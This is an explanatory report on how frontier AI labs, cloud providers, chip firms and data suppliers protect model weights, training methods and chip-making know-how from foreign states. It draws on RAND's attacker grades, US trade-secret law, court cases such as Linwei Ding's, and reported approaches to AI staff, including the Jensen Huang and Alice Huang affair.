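# How AI labs, cloud providers and chip firms protect their know-how from foreign states

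## What can be taken, and who tries to take it

A small number of companies hold the technical knowledge behind advanced artificial intelligence. Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Cloud providers, such as Amazon and Microsoft, run data centres where labs train their models and serve them to customers. Chip firms, such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, design or make the processors. Foreign governments want what these companies know, for economic and military reasons, and seek it through spying, hacking and legal means. The companies themselves are mostly responsible for protecting it.

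### How a frontier model comes to exist

A language model starts as a very large set of random numbers. The lab feeds the model text, and thousands of chips repeatedly adjust the numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. This stage, called pretraining, can take months. In post-training, the lab trains the model further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers, until it follows instructions well. Running the finished model for users is called inference.

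*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, names three inputs to this process: compute (the processing power of the chips), data and algorithms. People are also an input, since somebody has to notice that a training run is going wrong, or judge which ideas deserve an expensive test. An earlier RAND study (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023.

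### Four things an outsider can acquire

The most obvious target is the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the trained model. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND concentrated on weights because they are the product of all the chips, data and methods used to make them. A rival would need all of these to reproduce the model honestly, but a thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the file may reveal, and computing power for inference, which in 2024 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The defender's one advantage is the file's size. It can reach terabytes, and few people need to read all of it.

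Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build or run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count among them architectures such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, along with post-training methods and ways to run a model more cheaply. Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, while others can be explained in a few sentences of conversation. The researchers found no strong link between an insight's value and how hard it is to steal.

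Algorithmic insights are valuable because they save compute. One study found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is 1.5 halvings a year, a gain of 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8, which the study rounds to threefold. A developer that obtained a year of such progress from someone else could, on average, match a given result with about a third of the chips. It would still need those chips, and engineers able to use what it had obtained. Stolen weights provide a working model immediately, while a stolen insight improves every later model its new owner trains.

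The study uses the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of what insights are worth, not as an example of theft. DeepSeek's models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks despite far less training compute. The cost comparison needs care because DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, while analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

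Chip-making know-how covers processor design and manufacturing methods. A design exists largely as files. Manufacturing takes hundreds of steps whose settings engineers tune over years, and much of what they know is tacit, meaning that it comes from experience and documents do not fully record it. Some companies hold both chip and AI knowledge. A jury found that the former Google software engineer Linwei Ding had stolen trade secrets about the architecture of Google's own AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

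Finally, an attacker can copy some of a model's abilities without taking its weights, by training a second model on its outputs, which any customer can collect. This is known as distillation. Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. RAND lists distilling someone else's model as one route open to an attacker.

### State-linked actors and corporate rivals

A state-linked actor is an intelligence service, or a company, group or person that works for a state, takes direction from it or knowingly serves its aims. Accusers name China most often, and its government routinely rejects the accusations. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a news-agency summary of a New York Times investigation, also names Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors. The Times reporters read court filings and interviewed over 20 people, including security specialists,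 company staff and former investigators. Their reporting is good evidence of what people close to the problem in America worry about, but it does not count thefts by country. North Korea comes up mainly for its hacking budget, which RAND puts at an alleged $400 million to $800 million. That figure is a measure of capacity, not evidence that North Korean hackers have targeted AI models.

Companies also steal for themselves. In November 2026, a US jury convicted the Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei of conspiracy to steal trade secrets and of bank fraud (Sisak and Neumeister, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*, 2026). Prosecutors did not have to prove that a government was involved to win the trade secret conviction. Huawei rejects the verdict and plans to appeal (EconoTimes, *Huawei rejects US conviction for trade secret theft and fraud*, 2026).

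It is often hard to say whether a company acts for a state, because a firm can have a government shareholder, a subsidy and a state customer and still pursue its own profit. The U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) defines a "foreign instrumentality" as any entity "substantially owned, controlled, sponsored, commanded, managed, or dominated by a foreign government". Congress did not define "substantially". According to the 1996 Senate record, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *1128. 18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four* reproduces as guidance for prosecutors, the test is whether the government directs the company's activities in practice. Shareholding alone does not decide this, so a company may fall outside the definition even if a government owns most of its stock, and may fall within it if the government owns only 10 percent.

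The prosecution of Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise, involved a years-long dispute over how closely the company was tied to the state. In 2012 prosecutors charged it with economic espionage over DuPont's process for making a white pigment. Pangang claimed immunity as an instrumentality of the Chinese state. An appeals court rejected the claim in 2021 because the immunity statute requires direct majority ownership by the state, a narrower test than the one in the espionage law. Prosecutors could therefore keep arguing that Pangang was close enough to the state for the espionage charge but not for immunity. No jury decided the question, because the Justice Department dropped the case without giving a reason six days after the trial opened on 7 July 2026, according to the law firm Sidley's commentary, *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

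An individual's nationality is even weaker evidence that they are working for a state. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national and former OpenAI engineer, of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty, and IANS notes that prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government.

### Five grades of attacker

Because it is often unclear who an attacker is, it helps to grade attackers by what they can do. RAND consulted experts to define five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each grade has a matching security level, a set of defences meant to stop an attacker of that grade.

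| Grade | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attacker starts with | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with some security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking tools, no access | Individual professional hackers |
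| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; for an insider, the reverse | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, including specialists in human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
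| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The grades mark points on a continuum, and each includes the capacities of those below it. The budget grows a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and again from OC4 to OC5, and tenfold at the other two steps. The dollar figures can mislead when applied to states, because an intelligence service that already owns the tools pays only the extra cost of using them again. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat the estimate that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

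There is less evidence for the upper grades, OC4 and OC5. The experts RAND consulted agreed far less about what these attackers can do than about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do, and several with national security backgrounds said that most of the high-end state attacks they knew of had never become public.

An insider is someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, who passes on what they can reach. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put an insider acting alone, such as a disgruntled researcher, in the same grade as a ten-person hacking group because robust protection against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures overlap only in part. The insider usually has far less money and technical skill but is already inside, perhaps as a senior member of the research team. An employee whom a foreign service recruits and equips is better understood as part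 of an OC4 or OC5 operation, since OC4 operations include human intelligence work.

### Theft, espionage, broken terms and lawful learning

Where American law protects this knowledge, it mostly does so as trade secrets. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, lists three conditions. The information must not be generally known or readily ascertainable, its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because it is secret. A lab that fails to protect its methods may therefore lose its legal claim to them as well as its lead over competitors.

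A person commits theft of trade secrets by taking, copying or knowingly receiving them to benefit someone other than the owner economically, while intending or knowing that this will injure the owner. The same acts are economic espionage if the person intends or knows that they will benefit a foreign government, its instrumentality or its agent. An individual faces up to 10 years in prison for theft and up to 15 for espionage, under the U.S. Code's *1832. Theft of trade secrets* (2023) and the section before it. Both laws apply to conduct abroad only if the offender is American or an act furthering the crime takes place in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*.

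The outcome of Ding's case depended partly on whether he meant to benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors charged him under both laws for the same seven categories of secrets, and a jury convicted him on all fourteen counts in January 2026. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors had pointed to two state-controlled entities that they said Ding meant to help, and to his application for a government talent plan in Shanghai. But the judge was considering Ding's intent when he uploaded Google's files in spring 2023, and Ding did not apply to the plan until late that year. Chhabria called the prosecution's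 inference a "real stretch", according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*.

Ding is appealing the remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government still imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*), which it could do without a jury finding intent.

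AI companies commonly forbid customers to use a model's outputs to train a competing model. A customer who does it anyway has broken a contract, for which the company can close the account or sue, but has not necessarily stolen a trade secret. Under the U.S. Code, "improper means" of acquiring a secret include misrepresentation, which might cover accounts opened under false names, but exclude reverse engineering, which the customer could cite in its defense.

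The same definition leaves much know-how unprotected. A foreign company may read published papers, take apart a product it has bought, or arrive at a technique independently. It may also hire a lab's researchers for their ability, because under the Ninth Circuit's instruction the skills and talents that employees develop at work are not trade secrets. Specific facts can still be trade secrets, even if an employee takes them only in memory. Skills and facts are hard to separate in practice, since a researcher who remembers which approaches failed at one lab is unlikely to repeat them at the next.

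Classification applies to information that a government owns, produces or controls, which excludes most of what private labs and chip firms know. Chip export controls require licences to send advanced chips, chip-making machines and some related technical data to certain countries, so they do little to stop people from sharing an idea about training a model in conversation or taking it to a new employer.

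## Which organisations hold the knowledge that transfers most easily

A rival lab can start testing a few lines of stolen code within days, but a rival chip maker may need years to reproduce what a factory's stolen process documents describe, even though the law can protect both in the same way. How attractive an organisation is as a target therefore depends on the kind of knowledge it holds and on what else a thief would need to use it.

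### Six properties of an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe algorithmic insights by six properties, four of which affect how hard an insight is to protect. One of the four is size, because a short idea is easy to memorise or pass on. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He was asking for government help against espionage and gave no example, so the figure is only illustrative.

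Access means how many people need the insight for their work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that thousands of people across the labs could reach the most important secrets. He thought only dozens at any one lab needed the implementation details of a given breakthrough. These are one insider's impressions, but if they are roughly right, labs could have restricted access considerably.

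The medium is where the insight exists. A training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in its developers' memories, and a thief needs only one of these. Observability is how much outsiders can work out from the product. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, competitors knew that reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) were viable once OpenAI had released its first, o1, and several had their own versions within months. But customers may not be able to detect a subtle change to the training procedure.

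The remaining properties affect an insight's value to a thief. Transferability is how well the insight works on other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays useful, which depends on how soon something better replaces it and how soon somebody else discovers it independently. RAND's researchers think some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

### Eight kinds of holder

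RAND applies these properties to single insights. Applied to whole organisations, they allow only rough judgements about what each kind typically holds:

| Holder, with leading examples in 2026 | Size | Access | Medium | Observability | Transferability | Shelf life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta; in China, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai | From one sentence to terabytes of weights | Often broad among researchers | Code, documents, chat, memory | Mixed | High | Weeks to years |
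| Cloud providers: Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Large systems, plus customers' weights | Operations staff; fewer for customer data | Software, configurations, stored files | Low | Moderate for own methods, high for weights | Months for weights, longer for operations |
| Chip designers: Nvidia, AMD, Google; in China, Huawei | Very large design files | Big engineering teams | Files, software, memory | Partial, by taking chips apart | Moderate | A few years |
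| Contract chip makers: TSMC, Samsung, Intel; in China, SMIC | Settings for hundreds of steps | Split among specialist teams | Machine settings, documents, tacit skill | Low | Low without similar machines | Years |
| Equipment makers: ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Very large, spread over many suppliers | Split among teams and suppliers | Drawings, software, parts, tacit skill | Partial, for customers who own a machine | Low | Many years |
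| Data suppliers: Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI | From a page of instructions to large datasets | Staff and some contractors | Datasets, guidelines, project messages | Low | High | Months or longer |
| AI startups: Mistral AI, among others | Often small | Small teams that share most things | Code, chat, memory | Mixed | High | Weeks to years |
| Universities: MIT, Stanford, Berkeley, Tsinghua | Usually small | Open research groups | Papers, code, students' knowledge | High after publication | High, but rarely tested at scale | Until publication |

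The categories overlap. Google trains frontier models, rents out computing power and designs its own chips. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) lists the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that describes them as leading AI developers. Three are large cloud companies (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), and the others are Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, which does not belong to the forum, operates the largest known AI data centre, with computing capacity equal to about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

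In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index of model capability, narrowly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Both companies keep the weights of their best models secret, while many leading Chinese labs publish theirs. In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were all open-weight models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so nobody needs to steal its weights. Its developer may still have secrets worth taking, because a weights file does not include the training data or the record of failed experiments.

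Those failures are part of what separates labs from universities. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Finding out which ideas work at large scale takes more compute than most universities can afford. A university's unpublished idea may be very valuable, but a thief would have to pay for large experiments to find out. Startups vary more in how much they know about training at scale. Researchers move from OpenAI to smaller labs, such as Mistral AI in France, and bring their experience of large training runs with them.

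Data suppliers recruit experts to write and grade the examples that labs use for training. One of them, Mercor, is valued at $10 billion and supplies Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026). Hackers breached Mercor and may have exposed several labs' criteria for selecting data, their labelling instructions and their training strategies (The Next Web, 2026), though Nolan called similar reports unconfirmed. Mercor is unusual because it can see part of the methods of several labs that hide those methods from one another.

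Cloud providers also work for competing labs, but mostly hold different knowledge. Their own expertise is in running huge numbers of chips together, including moving data between them and recovering quickly when some fail. Much of this depends on how each provider has built its data centres. A thief could far more easily use the customers' model weights that they store or run.

### A working model or a better method

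A thief can run a stolen model or adapt it to a new purpose with modest extra training. The thief may also learn some of the techniques behind the model from its weights, but not how to train a better one. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that stealing GPT-4 without knowing how it was trained would do little for China. He expected weights to become far more valuable once models could do AI research, because a thief could then use the stolen model to develop its successors.

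The advantage from a stolen model also fades as free alternatives improve. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January 2026 and the time of its analysis. Someone who stole a leading closed model on the day of its release would therefore have had a better model than the free ones for about four months, or longer if they stole it before release.

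RAND uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method based on people's ratings of a model's answers, to illustrate the more lasting value of an insight. A rival that had obtained the method before publication would have gained no new model, but it could have made every language model it trained afterwards much more useful. It would have kept that advantage until others learned the method too.

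A thief without the chips, data and engineers to use an insight could still sell it to someone better equipped. Some post-training and inference techniques also require fewer of these resources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say small teams could apply such techniques to publicly available models.

For rivals that want to build frontier models, the number of chips matters most. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, written for Epoch AI, Anson Ho doubts that copied methods could make up for a gap of that size. Even a lab that learned a competitor's methods on the day of a model's release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would move on in that time. The leading labs also learn from their rivals by reading their papers and hiring their researchers. MiniMax and Zhipu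 still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they have to find out for themselves what works, despite what they learn from others.

Ho was writing about gossip, job moves and reconstruction from public information. A thief with a lab's code and experiment records would get a fuller account, including what failed, and could skip some experiments. His argument is therefore stronger as a description of ordinary leakage than as an upper limit on what theft could achieve. The three-month delay would apply in either case.

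### What a year's lead in methods is worth

The eight-month halving time that RAND cites comes from a 2024 study led by Ho and is equivalent to a factor of about 2.8 a year. Suppose a lab is one year behind in its methods and plans a $100 million training run. If it obtained all the methods it lacked, it could get the same result for about $35 million ($100 million / 2.8), or spend the full $100 million and train a better model.

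The study covers 2012 to 2023, and most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, then estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given point on the scale was falling. Its central estimate was a factor of six a year, with a range of 1 to 50. The result depends heavily on how much a model gains from extra compute alone, and there was enough data to measure this for only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama.

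In February 2026 Ho gave a rough best guess of about ten, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level of capability. At the low end, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, by the MIT researcher Hans Gundlach, estimates 1.6 for models with a fixed size and a fixed amount of data.

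| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for a fixed result | Cost of the $100 million run with methods one year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6 times | $63 million |
| 2024 study cited by RAND, for 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | $35 million |
| Amodei at CFR, March 2025 | 4 times | $25 million |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times (1 to 50) | $17 million ($2 million to $100 million) |
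| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10 times (2 to 50) | $10 million ($2 million to $50 million) |
| MIRI | About 60 times | $1.7 million |

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) draws on a different kind of evidence, the price of using models. After separating out the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes a roughly threefold gain each year to better algorithms. This is similar to the older training estimate, but it does not belong in the same calculation because it concerns the cost of running a model.

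Ho led or wrote three of the training estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. He also acknowledges a criticism by the researcher Parker Whitfill that the 2024 method could have overstated the rate of growth by as much as nine times. Gains of several times a year seem likely, but the $35 million figure is best read as a worked example.

A thief may also receive less than the full factor. Ho now suspects that most of the measured progress comes from better training data, which a description of an algorithm does not include. This would make data suppliers more valuable targets. He points out that Surge AI alone had revenue of over $1 billion in 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data.

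*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested well-known innovations from 2012 to 2023 by training small language models with and without them. Together, these innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, whereas the 2024 study implies a factor of 22,000 for the whole period. The paper attributes most of the difference to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. These were the move from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In the paper's tests, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

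If that pattern holds for today's secrets, a rival with a large cluster would gain much more from a stolen method than a small company would. The evidence is only suggestive, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the learned numbers in a model) and Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate a long way to frontier scale. Both of the big changes were also published openly, the transformer by Google researchers in 2017 and the balancing rule by DeepMind in 2022. The historical average therefore mostly reflects knowledge that nobody had to steal, and is a poor guide to what remains secret.

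Leading labs are also adding chips. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Combined with a 2.8-fold yearly gain from methods, this would make the leaders 14 times as effective after a year (5 × 2.8). A rival that stole a full year of methods but added no chips would become 2.8 times as effective.

### Why chip-making knowledge moves slowly

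A training method is mostly software, and with some adaptation it works on any large cluster of suitable chips. Instructions for manufacturing a chip, however, are written for particular machines in a particular factory. On another machine, the same temperature, gas pressure and duration for a single step can ruin the wafer, the disc of silicon that carries the chips. A thief with a full set of documents would still have to obtain the machines, hire people who know from experience how to run them and spend a long time on trial production, measuring the defects on each batch of wafers and adjusting the settings.

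Obtaining the machines is itself a major obstacle to making the most advanced chips. Manufacturers print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines for this. ASML relies on outside specialists, such as Zeiss for the mirrors, so a thief who stole ASML's files would still not learn how to make every part.

Chip designs are easier to transfer than manufacturing processes. But engineers prepare the design files for one manufacturer's process, so a thief who could not use that manufacturer would have to redo much of the work. General ideas about architecture and methods for linking chips together transfer more easily than design files. The secrets that Linwei Ding took from Google included such linking methods.

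Amodei told the CFR audience that Huawei was about four years behind Nvidia and that the gap might take ten or twenty years to close. He buys chips rather than making them, and he was arguing for tighter export controls, so the estimate comes from an outsider with a stake in the policy. Part of the gap comes from restrictions on chip-making machines, which stolen designs would not remove.

Stolen manufacturing know-how is more useful to a thief that already runs a chip factory one or two generations behind the leaders. Such a thief has many of the machines and experienced engineers it needs, and could use a competitor's settings to decide which adjustments to try first. Manufacturing processes also stay in use for many years, so information can still be valuable if it arrives late.

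### A ranking of the holders

The ranking below assumes that the thief has plenty of chips and engineers, as a large state-backed AI company might, and wants results within about a year. It is based on the reasoning above, not on measured losses, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues chose not to estimate the damage from particular thefts.

1. Frontier labs that keep their weights secret come first. They hold working models, the methods for building the next ones and the results of expensive experiments, and a rival lab could start using all of these almost immediately.
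2. Cloud providers come next because of the weights they host. Their own knowledge of how to run data centres would be useful too, but more slowly.
3. Data suppliers hold only part of each lab's methods, but that part is easy to reuse and may come from several labs at once.
4. AI startups may know as much as a frontier lab about one technique. Most have tested their ideas on far fewer chips.
5. Chip designers hold architectures and software that a rival could learn from within a year, although a new chip would take longer.
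6. Contract chip makers could help a competing factory within a few years, and would be of little use to an AI lab.
7. Equipment makers hold knowledge that takes longest to use, because a thief would also need their suppliers' skills.
8. Universities come last because they publish most of what they know. Theft would mainly give someone an earlier look.

The top position in this ranking is the most certain, while second and third place could easily change. If a cloud provider encrypts a lab's weights so well that its own staff cannot read them, an attacker inside the provider gains much less, and data suppliers move up. They also move up if Ho is right that better data explains most of the recent progress. Startups are hard to place as a group, since one founded by senior researchers from a frontier lab may hold more transferable knowledge than a much larger company.

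The time limit matters most for the chip industry. A government planning ten years ahead might rank contract chip makers and equipment makers near the top, because a shortage of advanced chips limits what it can do with any stolen training method.

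## How AI researchers and staff are approached

A frontier lab can lock down its servers, but foreign intelligence services can still approach its researchers at the gym, at conferences or by email. Befriending a researcher may be the easiest way to learn a method that takes only a few sentences to explain. In *China's spy network in the Golden State*, Winton and Jarvie quote William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, on why China is so interested in California. He points to the state's combination of technology companies, research universities and many scientists and engineers, and says Silicon Valley gives access to innovations "at their earliest stages".

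*China's spies have long been rampant in Silicon Valley* (Dorfman and Cadell, 2026) describes Chinese and Russian spying there, and similar activity by American allies such as France and Israel, as "something of an open secret". Former FBI officials told Dorfman and Cadell that companies and the US government had sometimes played down or suppressed investigations for fear of hurting a company's business. This is one reason so few cases reach court and much of the public evidence consists of anonymous interviews, company warnings and accusations by politicians.

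### Chance meetings and romantic approaches

In a honey trap, someone uses romance or sex to win a target's trust and thereby gain information or influence. The most detailed recent account from an AI company is in the December 2026 New York Times investigation that IANS summarised. An engineer in Google's AI division told the newspaper that a woman approached him at an Equinox gym in New York earlier that year. She claimed to come from a small Californian town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He thought something "felt off" and reported her to Google's security team, which later told him she was most likely a spy.

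A second person confirmed the engineer's account, so the meeting itself is fairly well supported. The security team concluded that she was a spy, but the summary gives no reasons and names no country. If she invented the home town, she had probably looked him up first. That would fit a planned approach, but a private individual can also look up a stranger before starting a conversation.

A member of the same security team estimated that suspected honey traps had nearly doubled over the past year. The estimate came without a starting number, so it could mean a rise from three to six or from 50 to 100. It also counts suspicions, which depend on how alert employees are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all advised their staff in 2026 to be careful with strangers, and OpenAI's counterintelligence training covers honey traps, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026). Employees who have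 just read such advice will probably report encounters they would once have ignored, so reports could double even if the number of approaches stayed the same.

Older claims about honey traps have weaker support. In 2025 The Times of London described a Russian woman who allegedly married an American aerospace engineer while secretly gathering intelligence. Ynetnews' *Chinese and Russian 'honeytrap' spies target US tech workers, report shows* repeats the story, which comes from one unnamed former intelligence officer and does not concern AI. The Times also quoted James Mulvenon of Pamir Consulting, which advises American companies investing in China. He said he was receiving "an enormous number of very sophisticated LinkedIn requests" from attractive young Chinese women, according to NDTV. Mulvenon's account is easier to check because he gave his name, but ordinary fraudsters also use such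 profiles.

### Jensen Huang and Alice Huang

The best-known allegation of a honey trap concerns Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia's chips. The two are not related. On 5 November 2026, three chairmen of House committees called Alice Huang a "publicly reported" Chinese intelligence asset. With that phrase, they relied on press reports and offered no evidence of their own. China's Foreign Ministry called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated", IANS reports.

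American intelligence agencies are divided over whether she was a formal Chinese operative or an ordinary citizen whom the state had co-opted, according to CNN reporting cited in The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026). A formal operative would probably have had a plan from the start of the relationship, whereas the state might have approached an ordinary citizen only after she had got to know Huang.

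Huang was briefly out of his job in November and has since returned. House investigators questioned him behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and he answered questions in public before the Senate Banking Committee two days later (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife and that his "affairs brought turmoil to the company". He wrote that he had never given Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information and had not believed she was a spy. *James Bond Is Back. So Is Spying* (2026) reports that Nvidia's board had earlier said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets.

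Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified to the House for nine hours on 2 December. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told reporters that Teter had "absolutely" contradicted Jensen Huang (Paoletto, 2026, *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang*). Nvidia replied that Teter's testimony built on Huang's. Both men spoke to the House in private, so the public knows their testimony mainly through summaries by politicians and Nvidia.

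The fullest summary is *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), by the Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to the summary, Teter learned in 2025 that Jensen Huang and two senior Nvidia executives had met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss the Singaporean government's investigation of her. Teter then asked American export enforcement officials about their own inquiry into Megaspeed, and they told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open investigation. When the House interviewers asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang, Teter answered that one "must consider the possibility". He said he had ordered Nvidia to stop selling to Megaspeed in October 2025.

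Alice Huang also tried to get a job at Nvidia. According to the committee's summary, she approached a group of Nvidia employees in Beijing in May 2026 and asked for a government affairs post in China, which she did not get. Paoletto reports that the Democratic representative Gregory Meeks described the same testimony slightly differently, saying she asked Jensen Huang himself. The job could have given her an early view of Nvidia's dealings with governments.

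The relationship and her access to Nvidia's leadership are therefore well supported. Nobody has publicly shown that she worked for Chinese intelligence or obtained technical secrets. The official inquiries are mostly about whether restricted chips reached China. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren saying that the main questions were about his company's profits and national security, not whom Huang had slept with. Huang acknowledged to the senators that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, and wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was involved. If there was an intelligence operation, it could have succeeded through chip sales and introductions without obtaining any design files.

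Huang also wrote that the US government had never given him a defensive briefing, a warning that officials can give someone they believe a foreign service is targeting. Yet President Donald Trump had for a year held back information about Huang's involvement with a Chinese operative, for fear of damaging Nvidia, according to New York Times reporting that Dorfman and Cadell cite. If both accounts are right, the government suspected that Huang had been approached and did not warn him. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, blames the company. In the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026), he accused both Huang and Teter of "alarming cluelessness about China’s espionage efforts". Huang partly concedes the point, writing that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough.

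### Conversations at conferences and paid talks

Elicitation means drawing out sensitive information through seemingly ordinary conversation. Conferences suit it because researchers go there to discuss their work, and a spy's questions can sound like a colleague's. Even a partial answer, such as a mention of a failed experiment, can help a rival.

In 2026, labs advised staff to avoid strangers at industry events and not to drink alone in hotel bars, and some companies discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad, IANS reports. These precautions suggest what security teams fear, and may reflect incidents they have kept private, but they do not show that anyone has obtained an AI method through such approaches. Such a case would be hard to document, since a researcher who has said too much may never realise it.

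The clearest example of the technique comes from aviation. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, used a false name and the cover of a scientific association to cultivate engineers at Western aerospace companies. In 2017 a GE Aviation engineer accepted an invitation to speak at a university in Nanjing for a fee and travel expenses. Xu later asked him for technical information about the company's fan blades. By then the FBI was working with the engineer and his employer. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018 when he travelled to Belgium to meet the engineer, and an American jury convicted him in 2021 of conspiracy to commit economic espionage.

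This evidence is much stronger than any of the honey-trap stories because a jury examined it. Xu's side began with a flattering and apparently harmless request, paid for it, and asked for protected information only after the engineer had accepted money and hospitality. An invitation to advise a foreign company on AI could follow the same course, although most paid consulting is legitimate.

### Research funding and talent programmes

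Money can also reach researchers through institutions. In September 2026 the British security service MI5 said that a research institution linked to China had funded academic work on AI and cybersecurity in Britain and secretly passed the results to Chinese intelligence, according to The Korea Daily. MI5 suggested that more than 100 researchers might have helped unknowingly. MI5 can draw on secret evidence that outsiders cannot check. Even if the claim is correct, the loss is hard to judge, because academics publish much of what they find. The institution may have gained little more than an early look at some projects, or it may have learned about unpublished work and the people who could do more of it.

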